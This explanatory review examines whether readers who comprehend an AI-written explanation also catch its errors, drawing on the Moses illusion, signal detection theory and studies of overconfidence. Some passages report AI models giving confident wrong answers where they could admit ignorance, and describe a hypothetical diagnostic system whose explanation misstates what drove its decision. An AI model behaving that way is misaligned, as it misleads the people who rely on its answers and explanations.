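# Whether comprehending an AI explanation predicts the ability to detect its errors

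## What counts as comprehending an explanation, and what counts as catching an error in it?

People increasingly learn about medicine, mathematics and programming from AI-written explanations, some of which are wrong. Psychologists of reading, education researchers and computer scientists have all studied versions of the question of whether a person who understands such an explanation also notices when it is false. Here, comprehending an explanation means grasping its content, whether or not that content is true. Catching an error means judging that some part of the explanation is false or does not follow from the rest.

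Suppose a patient asks an AI system about a screening test. The system replies that the test detects 99% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and that one person in 1,000 is ill. It concludes that a positive result means a 99% chance of illness. The patient can repeat all the figures, put the argument in her own words and relay it accurately to her husband, even though its conclusion is false.

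The true figure is about 2%. Take 100,000 people. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 of them are ill, and the test finds 99 of those. The other 99,900 are healthy, and the test flags 5% of them, which is 4,995 people. The chance that a person with a positive result is ill is therefore

99 / (99 + 4,995) = 99 / 5,094 ≈ 1.9%.

The reply gives the chance that an ill person tests positive (99%) as the chance that a person who tests positive is ill, which is actually 1.9%. Its first three statements can all be true, and the fourth seems to follow from them. To find the error, the patient has to combine three numbers that the reply only lists. Without that calculation, even careful rereading gives her no figure to compare with the 99%.

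Leading models rarely make mistakes on a textbook problem like this one, but they still give wrong answers where they could have admitted ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test, where models get a much smaller share of all questions wrong. The top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly, and its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it got about 12% wrong.

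### Levels of comprehension

The word "understanding" covers several different achievements, which psychologists usually separate using a scheme from the work of Walter Kintsch. The lowest level is the exact wording, which, according to the psychologists Graesser and Zwaan, readers mostly remember only for the clause they are reading. The textbase, the reader's memory of the statements a text makes and how they connect, lasts longer. For the screening test, the textbase is four statements and a "therefore", which is enough for a good restatement.

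The situation model is the level above the textbase, the reader's picture of what the text describes. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. The first explains that blood gets from the atria to the ventricles below through gaps in the dividing walls. The second calls these gaps valves and compares them to trapdoors because they open only one way. To picture this, a reader must already know, or remember from earlier in the lesson, that the heart has two halves, each with an upper and a lower chamber. A reader who never makes that connection may still recite the sentences and correctly report that they are about valves, but a correct textbase is not enough to answer a question about how the heart works when the sentences leave the answer unstated.

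A richer situation model helps a reader catch an error only if it includes the part of the situation where the error lies. For the screening test, one reader might picture a crowd of people, nearly all healthy, with positive results scattered through it. That reader has some chance of noticing how many of the positives are healthy. Another reader may picture one worried patient and one very accurate machine. This is also a situation model, and it fits the 99% figure well, but it leaves out the healthy people who test positive.

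The most demanding test of comprehension is to apply the content to a new case. For example, if the disease affects 1 person in 10, the test flags 9,900 ill people and 4,500 healthy people out of every 100,000, so a positive result means a 69% chance of illness. A patient who has learned the AI's rule will still answer 99%. She gets full marks if her answer is compared with the explanation and fails if it is compared with the facts. The two standards agree when the explanation is correct, so teachers seldom have to choose between them. In a study of false explanations, the choice determines whether the comprehension score measures understanding of the explanation or of the facts.

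Kintsch and Rawson also make a point about effort. They compare normal reading to perception more than to problem solving. Told that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under the log, most people simply see that the turtle was above the fish, without working through a rule about "above" and "under". Skilled readers turn to deliberate reasoning only when ordinary understanding breaks down. In the screening example nothing breaks down. (Readers do some checking without intending to, which psychologists call validation, but it is hard to see how that would produce a division sum.)

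How researchers test comprehension therefore matters. In *Effects of Valence and Emotional Intensity*, an experiment on emotional texts, participants answered two questions on wording, two on paraphrased meaning and two that required an inference. A single total score would not show which kinds of question a reader could answer. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* raises the concern that tests based on different theories measure different mental processes under the same name. If one study finds that comprehension correlates with error detection and another finds that it does not, the first may have tested inference and the second memory for sentences.

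### Knowing that, knowing how, and feeling that one knows

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people, make somewhat different distinctions. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how". Either can be shallow or deep. The paper's main example is a short computer program that prints the song "99 bottles" by repeating the same few lines of code while a counter falls from 99. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines repeat as long as the counter is above zero. Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77.

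The program prints "1 bottles" when its counter reaches one. No single line looks wrong, so a reader has to trace the loop almost to its end to notice the flaw. Buschmeier and colleagues treat noticing it as a mark of deep comprehension and repairing it as deep enabledness. That usage is reasonable, but if noticing the flaw is part of deep comprehension, the two are linked by definition. Whether comprehension predicts error detection is an open question only when researchers measure comprehension another way. They usually ask readers to restate the explanation, and Buschmeier and colleagues class summarising as a test of shallow comprehension.

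They also discuss "inert knowledge", which a person has but does not use, sometimes because she fails to see that it applies to the case in front of her. In the screening test example, a reader who has passed a statistics course and can write out Bayes' theorem (the general formula behind the sum above) would know enough to catch the error. She could still easily accept the 99% because the reply looks like medical advice and not like an exam question.

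The understanding a person reports can also differ from the understanding they show on a test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers that tested AI explanations on people. Some measured subjective understanding, typically by asking participants whether they agreed with a sentence such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Others measured objective understanding with a task, such as forward simulation, in which participants predict the system's output for a new case, or failure prediction, in which they predict when it will be wrong. The two kinds of measure often disagree. Across the survey, explanations tended to increase people's sense that they understood, but had mixed effects on task performance. A study that relies on questionnaires therefore measures the feeling of understanding, which a patient may have after reading a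 fluent reply about her screening test whether or not she understood it.

### Kinds of error

A reader can detect an internal error from the text alone. If the AI had written that 1 person in 1,000 is ill and two paragraphs later that the figure is 1 in 100, a reader could catch the error by remembering the first figure. The faulty "therefore" in the actual reply is also internal, because the three premises are enough to refute the conclusion. It is much harder to find, since the reader must work out which calculation to do and then do it.

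Readers can detect an external error only by comparing the explanation with facts outside it. Suppose the reply's calculation had been correct and given 1.9%, but the disease actually affects 1 person in 100. The true chance of illness after a positive result is then 17% (990 ill people among 5,940 positives). To notice the error, the reader has to know how common the disease is or look it up. A reader who reasons well but has no medical knowledge might catch every internal error in a medical explanation but no external ones, so a study that plants only one kind of error does not measure how well readers detect the other.

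AI systems also explain their own decisions, and these explanations can be wrong about the world or about the system. Suppose a system examines a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia "because of the cloudy area in the lower left lung". This implies that the lung has a cloudy area of the kind pneumonia causes, and that this area led to the diagnosis. The system may instead have responded to a label that one hospital prints on its films, in which case the explanation misdescribes the system even if the lung is cloudy. Or the system may have responded to the cloudy area, but the area is only the shadow of a rib, so the claim about the lung is false. Both claims can also be false. A radiologist can check the claim about the lung by looking at the film. Checking the claim about the system requires erasing the label, running the image again and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Rong and colleagues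 accordingly separate studies of whether people understand an explanation from studies of whether they understand the model behind it.

Experiments also differ in what a reader must do to get credit for catching an error. The loosest standard requires only that the reader say the explanation is wrong. By that standard, a patient who rejected the screening reply because she distrusts all medical tests would score as well as someone who had worked out the 1.9%. Stricter experiments ask readers to point to the faulty step or correct it.

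### Why a count of caught errors is not enough

Even under the loose standard, counting caught errors can mislead. Suppose readers judge a mix of correct and wrong explanations. The hit rate is the share of wrong explanations that a reader judges wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct explanations that the reader judges wrong. Someone who calls every explanation wrong has a hit rate of 100%, but also a false alarm rate of 100%, and so has not distinguished the wrong explanations from the correct ones.

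Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, combines the two rates. It assumes that each explanation arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong explanations arouse more on average, and that the reader says "wrong" whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of explanation, the distance between the two peaks is the reader's sensitivity:

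d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of zero means the reader cannot tell wrong explanations from correct ones. Response bias is the tendency to call explanations wrong, or to call them right, and depends on where the threshold lies. A common measure of it is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which is negative for readers who lean towards "wrong" and positive for readers who lean towards "right". Three invented readers show how the measures can differ.

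| Reader | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Carla | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

Ben has the highest hit rate of the three, although his verdicts carry no information. Carla misses half the errors, but she tells wrong from correct almost as well as Ana does and is just more reluctant to object. Any study of a warning label or a training course faces the same problem. If participants catch more errors afterwards, they may have become more discerning or more suspicious of everything, and researchers need the false alarm rate to tell which.

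Hits and d' gave different results in a study of memory for text. In *Video, text, and memory*, participants were tested on the wording of a text immediately after reading, a day later or a week later. Hits on sentences that had appeared in the text fell clearly with the delay, which accounted for about 13% of the variation in hits but only about 1% of the variation in d'. Someone who looked only at hits would conclude that memory for wording had faded steadily over the week. But d' changed very little, partly because memory for exact wording is already poor soon after reading.

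In research on trust in AI, Rong and colleagues name the two mistakes overtrust, which is frequent agreement with a system's wrong decisions, and undertrust, which is infrequent agreement with its correct ones. A reader can easily replace overtrust with undertrust. As with a screening test, the harm from false alarms also depends on how common errors are. If 10 explanations in 100 are wrong, Ana rejects 8 of those and 18 of the 90 correct ones, so most of her rejections are mistaken.

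### Three senses of "predicts"

The claim that comprehension predicts error detection can mean three things, and each needs a different experiment.

The claim that comprehension predicts error detection can mean that people who comprehend better catch more errors. To test this, researchers give many readers the same explanations, score each reader on comprehension and on detection, and check whether readers who score higher on one also score higher on the other. Even if they do, comprehension may not be the cause. Knowing some statistics, for example, makes the screening reply easier to follow and its conclusion easier to refute.

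The claim that comprehension predicts error detection can also be about one person across many texts. It would then mean that she catches more errors in the explanations she feels she understands than in those that confuse her. This is the version that matters to someone deciding which answers to double-check, since readers always have a sense of how well they understand but rarely have a test score.

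The claim can also be about whether an explanation's clarity affects how many readers catch its errors. To test this, researchers can write a clear and a clumsy version of the same false content, randomly assign readers to one, and compare how many catch the error. A company that wants its AI system to explain things more clearly needs this result, because a correlation between people's comprehension and their error detection doesn't show what happens when the explanation itself becomes clearer.

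Better comprehension can go with more error detection when we compare readers, but with less when we compare versions of an explanation. Suppose statisticians catch the screening error 80% of the time in a clumsy version and 70% in a clear one, novices catch it 30% of the time in the clumsy version and 20% in the clear one, and false alarms are the same throughout. The statisticians comprehend both versions better than the novices and catch more errors, but the clearer version leads both groups to catch fewer.

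## Why can people follow a false statement without noticing that it is false?

Readers compare what they read with what they already know, usually without deciding to. But in many experiments, people miss about half of the conflicts between a false statement they understand and a fact they know, even when the experimenters have warned them to expect errors.

### How readers check a text

The RI-Val model, which the psychologists O'Brien and Cook built on Kintsch's work, divides reading into resonance, integration and validation. As Frick and Schüler (2026) explain in *Validation of illustrated texts*, resonance occurs when a sentence activates whatever in memory resembles it, whether an earlier line of the text or a fact learned years ago. In integration, the reader links active ideas through the concepts they share. Validation then checks roughly whether the linked ideas agree, based on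 how many features they have in common, and may miss how those features relate to each other.

These processes start automatically, overlap in time and run to completion. The reader moves on as soon as the text seems coherent enough for her purposes, so she may already be reading the next sentence when the check on the previous one finishes.

The patient in the screening example reads that a positive result means a 99% chance of illness. On this model, the sentence activates the earlier statement that the test detects 99% of people who have the disease. The two statements involve the same test, disease and number, and differ only in direction. The first gives the share of people testing positive who are ill, while the second gives the share of ill people who test positive. A rough match can easily miss this difference.

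Checking can also fail earlier, when the reader doesn't activate the relevant knowledge from memory. A patient who never knew how common the disease is can't recall the correct figure when the AI system misstates it. A patient who knows Bayes' theorem may still not think of it.

Readers often miss even a simple contradiction within a text. In one story that researchers use, a character sees some men playing a card game. After several sentences about other things, a sentence refers to the men playing chess. People read that sentence and the next one more slowly than people whose version had mentioned chess from the start, which suggests that they notice something is wrong. But when Singer and colleagues (2023) took stories that had slowed readers down in an earlier experiment and asked people outright whether each sentence fitted everything before it, people accepted nearly half of the contradictory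 sentences.

Frick and Schüler repeated the task and added pictures of the earlier detail, such as the card game, to some of the stories. In the first experiment, with 180 adults and 20 stories, the pictures made no difference to how often participants noticed the contradictions, although pictures usually help people understand and remember a text. Across three experiments, participants overlooked 40% or more of the contradictions, and they missed even more when the later sentence conflicted only with a picture. These were the easiest kind of internal error to catch, because a reader only had to remember one word.

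A reader can register a conflict without becoming aware of it. In Richter and Maier's two-step model of validation, a fast, automatic check comes first. If the check finds a problem, the reader may then stop and work out what is wrong. Whether she does depends partly on why she is reading and how much coherence she demands.

### The Moses illusion

In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah, not Moses, took the animals. Erickson and Mattson had told participants that some questions might be unanswerable. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), participants who knew the right facts still answered 52.3% of the four trick questions as if nothing were wrong. When the errors appeared in statements to be judged true or false, participants accepted 26.5%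 of them. The illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

Psychologists call this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect." A patient who reads an AI explanation to find out what her test result means is looking for an answer, which is closer to the task that produced the 52.3%. The lower figure came from participants who read statements, as she does, but who had been asked to judge whether each one was true.

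Not knowing the relevant facts explains very little of the effect. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and each question included the option to say that it could not be answered in this form. They then tested participants on the key facts directly (which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark?). For 54% of the distorted questions, participants had chosen the answer that would have been correct without the distortion. Excluding questions whose key fact they could not supply lowered this only to 52%.

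In the same experiment, participants called about 32% of the distorted questions unanswerable, with a false alarm rate of about 2% on the sound ones. A single reader with those rates would have a sensitivity (d') of about 1.5 and a bias (c) of about 1.2. Like Carla in the earlier table, she would tell wrong from correct fairly well but seldom object.

Participants seem to miss the error, rather than notice Moses and politely answer the question they think was meant. In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told some people to ignore such slips and others to catch them. If everyone noticed the slips, catching them should have been at least as easy as ignoring them, since ignoring them requires an extra step. But the people told to ignore them were faster and more accurate. Lack of effort is not the main cause either. In another of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, students could earn up to €12 for correct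 answers and lost money for wrong ones. They gave 16% fewer illusory answers than students who were not paid by results, but still fell for about 40% of the distorted questions.

The leading explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares the question with the remembered story of the Ark and accepts it if enough of the parts agree. The animals, the Ark and the number all fit, and Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament patriarch. Nixon has too little in common with Noah for readers to accept the substitution. Marsh and Yang (2017) point out that accepting near matches is sensible, because everyday speech is full of slips and listeners would understand very little if they stopped at each one.

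Partial matching predicts that reminding people of the right fact will help little, since failing to recall the fact isn't what causes the error. Reder and Kusbit tested this by having some participants study the relevant facts just before the questions. Participants fell for 31% of the distortions after studying the facts and 35% without studying them, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a thesis that surveys two decades of this research. Inactive knowledge may well explain other illusions, but here people had just studied the facts and still missed most of the errors they would have missed otherwise.

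People are also more likely to miss an error in a subordinate clause than in a main clause. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked people to underline false information planted in short explanatory paragraphs, which makes their study one of the closer parallels to checking an AI explanation. One test sentence said that bloodletting was "generally accomplished with the aid of rats" (it should have been leeches). According to Büttner, people found 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses, probably because readers treat a subordinate clause as settled background. A writer who puts a false premise in a "since" or "which" clause therefore makes it harder to catch, even unintentionally.

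Some methods that help people catch more errors mainly make them more suspicious. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) had people study facts with the key name in capitals before answering the questions. The participants then caught more distortions but also rejected more undistorted questions, so Büttner concludes that they had lowered their threshold for calling a question distorted, not become better at detecting errors. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) found a similar drawback to a hard-to-read typeface in two experiments. It helped people notice misleading questions but lowered the share of correct answers to an undistorted question.

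### First impressions and second thoughts

According to a popular account of the Moses illusion, the quick, intuitive answer is always "two" and only slow, deliberate thought can correct it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, tested this by collecting two answers to each question. Participants first answered within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked.

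In an experiment with 100 participants and 20 questions, half of them distorted, participants answered 20% of the distorted questions correctly under pressure and 36% correctly after thinking further. When their second answer was right, their first had already been right 46% of the time, so some people spot the error at once. That share fell to 28% when Beucler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a four-second limit and a harder pattern.

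People who were fooled also had some doubts. In the first experiment, their average confidence in a wrong first answer to a distorted question was 72%, compared with 90% for a right first answer to an undistorted one. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people have two competing intuitions, one that the answer is "two" and another that something is wrong with the question. In a third experiment, they replaced Moses with Goliath, who is less like Noah. How closely the substituted character resembled Noah tended to affect both how often people's first answers were right and how much they doubted the wrong ones.

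This doubt was unevenly spread, however. Participants who went on to correct themselves had been much less sure of their first answer. Those who gave a wrong answer twice, which happened with 63% of the distorted questions, had been only slightly less sure than people answering sound questions correctly. In the first experiment, that small difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed "don't know" answers. The people who most needed a warning hardly got one. (How well a reader's sense of having understood tracks the errors in a text is a separate question, which researchers study with longer passages.)

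The results also suggest that advising people to slow down may help only to a limited extent. These participants missed nearly two-thirds of the errors even though they had unlimited time, a second look at the question and a constant reminder that it might be unanswerable.

### Experts, rare errors and highlighted errors

If partial matching works on whatever knowledge a reader has, then readers who know more should miss fewer errors but still miss some. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked biology and history graduate students questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when in fact they were searching for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some even when the experimenters had put the errors in bold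 and underlined them, so it is unlikely that they had just skipped the wrong word. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by a shortcut and never retrieve the relevant fact.

Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, varied the number of distorted questions and found that people were better at catching errors when errors were more common. People who missed an error were also more likely to use it later as the answer to a general knowledge question, even if they had known the right answer beforehand.

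That second finding creates a problem for the experiments, because researchers usually test knowledge after the trick questions and discard the cases where a participant gets the fact wrong. Some of those participants may have known the fact until they read the distorted question. Bottoms and colleagues point out that discarding these cases makes the illusion look weaker than it is.

None of these participants were reading AI explanations, so any lesson about AI is an inference. In most of the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler, half the questions were distorted, and participants knew that some would be. Someone who uses a good AI system for everyday questions may read dozens of correct explanations before a wrong one, and usually nobody tells her to expect it. If the effect of frequency carries over, she should catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did,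 and that share should shrink as systems improve. She could still accept fewer errors overall, because the systems would make fewer.

A reader who relaxes when errors are rare is not necessarily making a mistake. If only 1 explanation in 100 were wrong, Ana from the earlier table would reject about 25 correct explanations for every wrong one she caught. Most people would stop objecting long before the ratio got that high. It matters whether Bottoms and colleagues' participants became better at telling errors from correct items when errors were common, or only more willing to object, because a reader who has only raised her threshold for objecting can lower it again when the stakes are high.

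Pointing out which claims need checking can make readers more likely to repeat the false ones. Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, tested this with short stories that contained both true and false information about the world. They printed some of the phrases to be evaluated in red, so that readers only had to decide whether those claims were right, not find them. In a later quiz, readers were more likely to give the highlighted errors as answers, even when the errors contradicted well-known facts. Presumably they paid more attention to the red phrases without evaluating them, and so remembered them better.

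Related experiments also suggest that readers often fail to check what they read. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, found that a general warning did not stop students from picking up false facts from stories. Simplifying the stories to a reading level suited to 11- and 12-year-olds did not help either, although it should have left the students more attention for checking. They picked up fewer errors, though still some, when they had to press a key each time they found one. Fiction is an imperfect substitute for an AI explanation because readers may reasonably expect a novelist to make things up. However, that expectation should make readers more careful about taking facts from a story, and the students were evidently still not careful enough.

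### Does understanding a statement mean first believing it?

The experiments so far have not settled what happens at the moment a reader understands a statement. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that people cannot understand a statement without briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. He called this view Spinozan, after the philosopher, and contrasted it with the view he attributed to Descartes, that people understand an idea before deciding whether to accept or reject it.

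On Gilbert's view, a reader who is interrupted before she can reject a false statement will go on believing it, but interruption should not affect her belief in a true statement, which needs no further work. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to learn supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star". The word "true" or "false" followed each statement, and on some trials a tone interrupted the participant, who had to press a button. The interruptions made people more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not to remember true statements as false. In another experiment, people read crime reports, knowing that the statements printed in red were false. When the false statements made the crime sound worse, people who searched for digits while reading recommended longer prison sentences than people who read undisturbed.

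Tobias Richter and colleagues objected in 2009 that Gilbert's participants had no way to check the statements. Nobody knew what a monishna was, so participants could tell that a statement was false only from its label. When Richter's group used statements that people could check against firm knowledge, such as the false claim that soap is edible, distraction no longer made them remember false statements as true. The group took this as evidence that validation is part of comprehension and can reject false information early, as long as the reader can easily recall the relevant knowledge.

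They also devised the epistemic Stroop task, described in *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026). Participants read a statement one word at a time and then say whether the last word is spelled correctly. The truth of the statement is irrelevant to the spelling, but people take longer to answer "yes" after a false statement than after a true one. Participants seem to have registered the falsehood without being asked whether the statement was true, and this seems to have made it harder to answer "yes".

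This result makes it hard to argue that readers check statements only through deliberate effort. It doesn't entirely refute Gilbert, because a reader who accepted the statement for a fraction of a second and then rejected it could also be slow to answer "yes". Both sides' results indicate that a reader without relevant knowledge has no early defence against a false statement, which matters more to someone reading an AI explanation than that fraction of a second. Gilbert's account predicts that a distracted reader of an explanation about an unfamiliar drug will tend to keep believing whatever she has understood, even if the next paragraph retracts it. Richter's account covers readers who have the relevant knowledge, such as someone who immediately rejects the claim that soap is edible.

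The Moses illusion does not fit either account neatly. The reader has the relevant knowledge, so she should object according to Richter's account, and she has as much time as she wants, so she should be able to reject the error according to Gilbert's. The RI-Val model explains the illusion better because it proposes an automatic check for a rough match with what the reader knows. This check can detect a blatant falsehood, such as edible soap, but can make a near miss, such as Moses for Noah, feel right.

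Abendroth and Richter add that people may check claims against their opinions instead of their knowledge. They had people in Germany judge 56 true and false claims about 14 public controversies. One false claim was that German biomass could already meet all of the country's demand for fuel. Participants made more mistakes about false claims that agreed with their views, and took longer to judge those claims correctly. They were also slower to accept true claims that went against their views.

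The spelling task suggested that opinions also affect the automatic check. When claims agreed with participants' beliefs, their "yes" responses took about as long after false claims as after true ones, so the delay that usually shows someone has registered a falsehood was missing. Responses were slower after false claims that contradicted their beliefs. Both results held in a further experiment with 226 people that accounted for what they knew about each claim. A supporter of biofuels who reads in an AI explanation that German biomass could replace all imported fuel may therefore not hesitate, while an opponent with the same knowledge stops to check.

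## Does feeling that you have understood mean that you would have noticed a mistake?

Feeling that you have understood an AI explanation is a poor guide to whether you would have noticed a mistake in it. In experiments, many readers who miss a contradiction are confident that they understood the text, and people can feel just as well informed after a wrong explanation as after a correct one.

### Confident readers who missed contradictions

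Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each, on the Black Death, inflation and political media. In two of the three, the last sentence contradicted the one before it. The students knew the texts might contain contradictions, had practised on an example and could take as long as they liked. When they found a contradiction, they wrote down the numbers of the two sentences and explained the conflict. They then rated their understanding of each text from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed a contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

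Half the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, while the other half read two introductory paragraphs first. The contradictions came in two forms. For example, the Black Death text says that the plague left landlords with far fewer serfs. In the "given" version, the next sentence attributes the serfs' freedom to "the increase in their number", as if the reader already knew of an increase. In the "new" version, the next sentence says that the plague also killed many nobles, which broke the bond between serfs and lords and so increased the number of available workers.

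The counts that Glenberg and colleagues published give these results, with 47 readings in each row:

| Text | Found the contradiction | Rated comprehension 3 or 4 | Missed it but gave a 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, "given" | 89% | 77% | 6% |
| One paragraph, "new" | 68% | 66% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, "given" | 64% | 74% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, "new" | 38% | 85% | 51% |

Students found the fewest contradictions in the longer texts with a "new" contradiction, and those were also the texts they most often said they had understood. (One summary sentence in the paper says that the "given" version produced more illusions, but the counts and the abstract show the opposite.)

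Students were worse at detecting contradictions in the longer texts, not just more reluctant to report them. In texts that had no contradiction, students reported one in the last two sentences 15% of the time after one paragraph and 19% of the time after three. If we treat all the students as a single reader, sensitivity (d') falls from about 2.3 in the easiest condition to about 0.6 in the hardest.

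Across all 188 readings of contradictory texts, students found the contradiction in 97 of the 142 they rated 3 or 4 for understanding (68%) and in 25 of the 46 they rated 1 or 2 (54%). Feeling that they had understood therefore predicted detection weakly at most, and with so few low ratings the gap could be due to chance. Students found the contradiction about as often when they gave the highest rating, 4 (69%), as when they gave a 3 (68%).

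If the students had double-checked only the texts they rated 1 or 2, they would have reread 46 texts, which contained 21 of the 66 contradictions they had missed. A random selection of 46 texts would have contained about 16.

The real link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one. Students gave their ratings after searching for contradictions, and finding one may have lowered the rating, because a text that contradicts itself makes less sense. Some of the low ratings would then have come from the students who had read best.

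A contradiction between two adjacent sentences is relatively easy to find. In an earlier pilot study, Glenberg and colleagues used a 1,600-word text in which a late passage conflicted only with something the reader had to infer, which is closer to the screening example. Of the 24 readers, 92% were fairly or very certain that they understood that passage. In a second pilot study, 95% were, and when the researchers interviewed them afterwards, none said they had noticed the contradiction but not mentioned it. Many of these readers had not felt sure of the middle passage, so they could hardly be expected to find the contradiction, but that makes their confidence at the end more surprising.

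### Confidence as the default

Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand until something signals a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term, rather than actively monitoring their understanding. A phrase like "the increase in their number" can also signal a problem, because it sends the reader back to look for an increase that the text never mentioned. When the same contradiction is presented as a new conclusion, the reader has nothing to look for and just adds it to what she has read.

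The screening reply gives its reader no such signal, because it states a new conclusion, the 99%, in familiar words. But Beucler and colleagues found that people fooled by the Moses question were slightly less sure of their answers, so the signal may sometimes be weak rather than absent.

If readers are confident by default, a wrong explanation that is easy to follow should leave them as confident as a correct one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) tested this with 149 trainee primary school teachers, most of whom knew little physics. Each watched one of two videos about force. Both videos were just over two minutes long and used the same visuals, narrator and golf ball example. The correct video explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object stores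 force and stops when the force runs out.

Afterwards, the students rated statements such as "the video was scientifically correct" and "I understand what force means in physics" from 1 (total agreement) to 5 (total disagreement). The average was 1.66 among students who saw the wrong video and 1.71 among those who saw the correct one, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the students who saw the wrong video had learned the wrong physics. Their score for answers based on the misconception rose from 0.34 to 0.65 out of 1, while the other group's barely changed.

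These students understood the false explanation well enough to apply it to test questions, but feeling that they understood it did not help them notice that it was false. Stored force fits everyday experience (a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling), so a less intuitive error might have made them more suspicious. They may also have trusted the videos because researchers had chosen them.

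### Longer answers and easier texts

Language models usually give reasons for their answers. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

Steyvers and colleagues showed participants 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' own internal probabilities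 for their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. Ana from the earlier table would score 0.88 under the bell-curve assumptions behind d'.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Participants were most confident after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after replies without reasons. Yet their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

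When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, the model was right only 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, but their own answers were right just 33% of the time. So they could sometimes sense that an answer was doubtful without knowing enough to correct it.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now well out of date, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Current models would get far more of the questions right, so high confidence in them would more often be justified, but that alone would not help readers find the remaining errors. The participants also knew little about the subjects, and they rated the answer rather than their own understanding of it. An expert reading a long explanation in her own field may well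 benefit more from the extra reasons.

People were less confident when a model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at replies whose wording matched the model's internal probability, they found that people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. The participants could use a warning when the reply contained one, but they couldn't get an equally good warning from the explanation itself.

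In more recent studies, people using AI systems overestimated their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. Those who used a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. They were judging their results rather than an explanation, though people often judge both when they use an AI system to work something out.

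Easy wording also makes lay readers more confident. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people read arguments for medical claims, either full of technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the easy version were more confident in their own judgement of the claim and less keen to consult an expert, even though the wording had not made the medical question any easier to judge.

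Most of this research used invented claims so that readers would have no prior opinion about them. Scharrer and colleagues instead chose 43 students who firmly believed that humans are causing climate change. Easy wording affected the students' judgements only when a text supported what they already believed. The researchers suggest that difficult texts and unwelcome claims both remind readers that they are not experts. This explanation fits the idea that people feel confident until something interrupts them, and the result resembles what Abendroth and Richter found with false claims that matched people's opinions.

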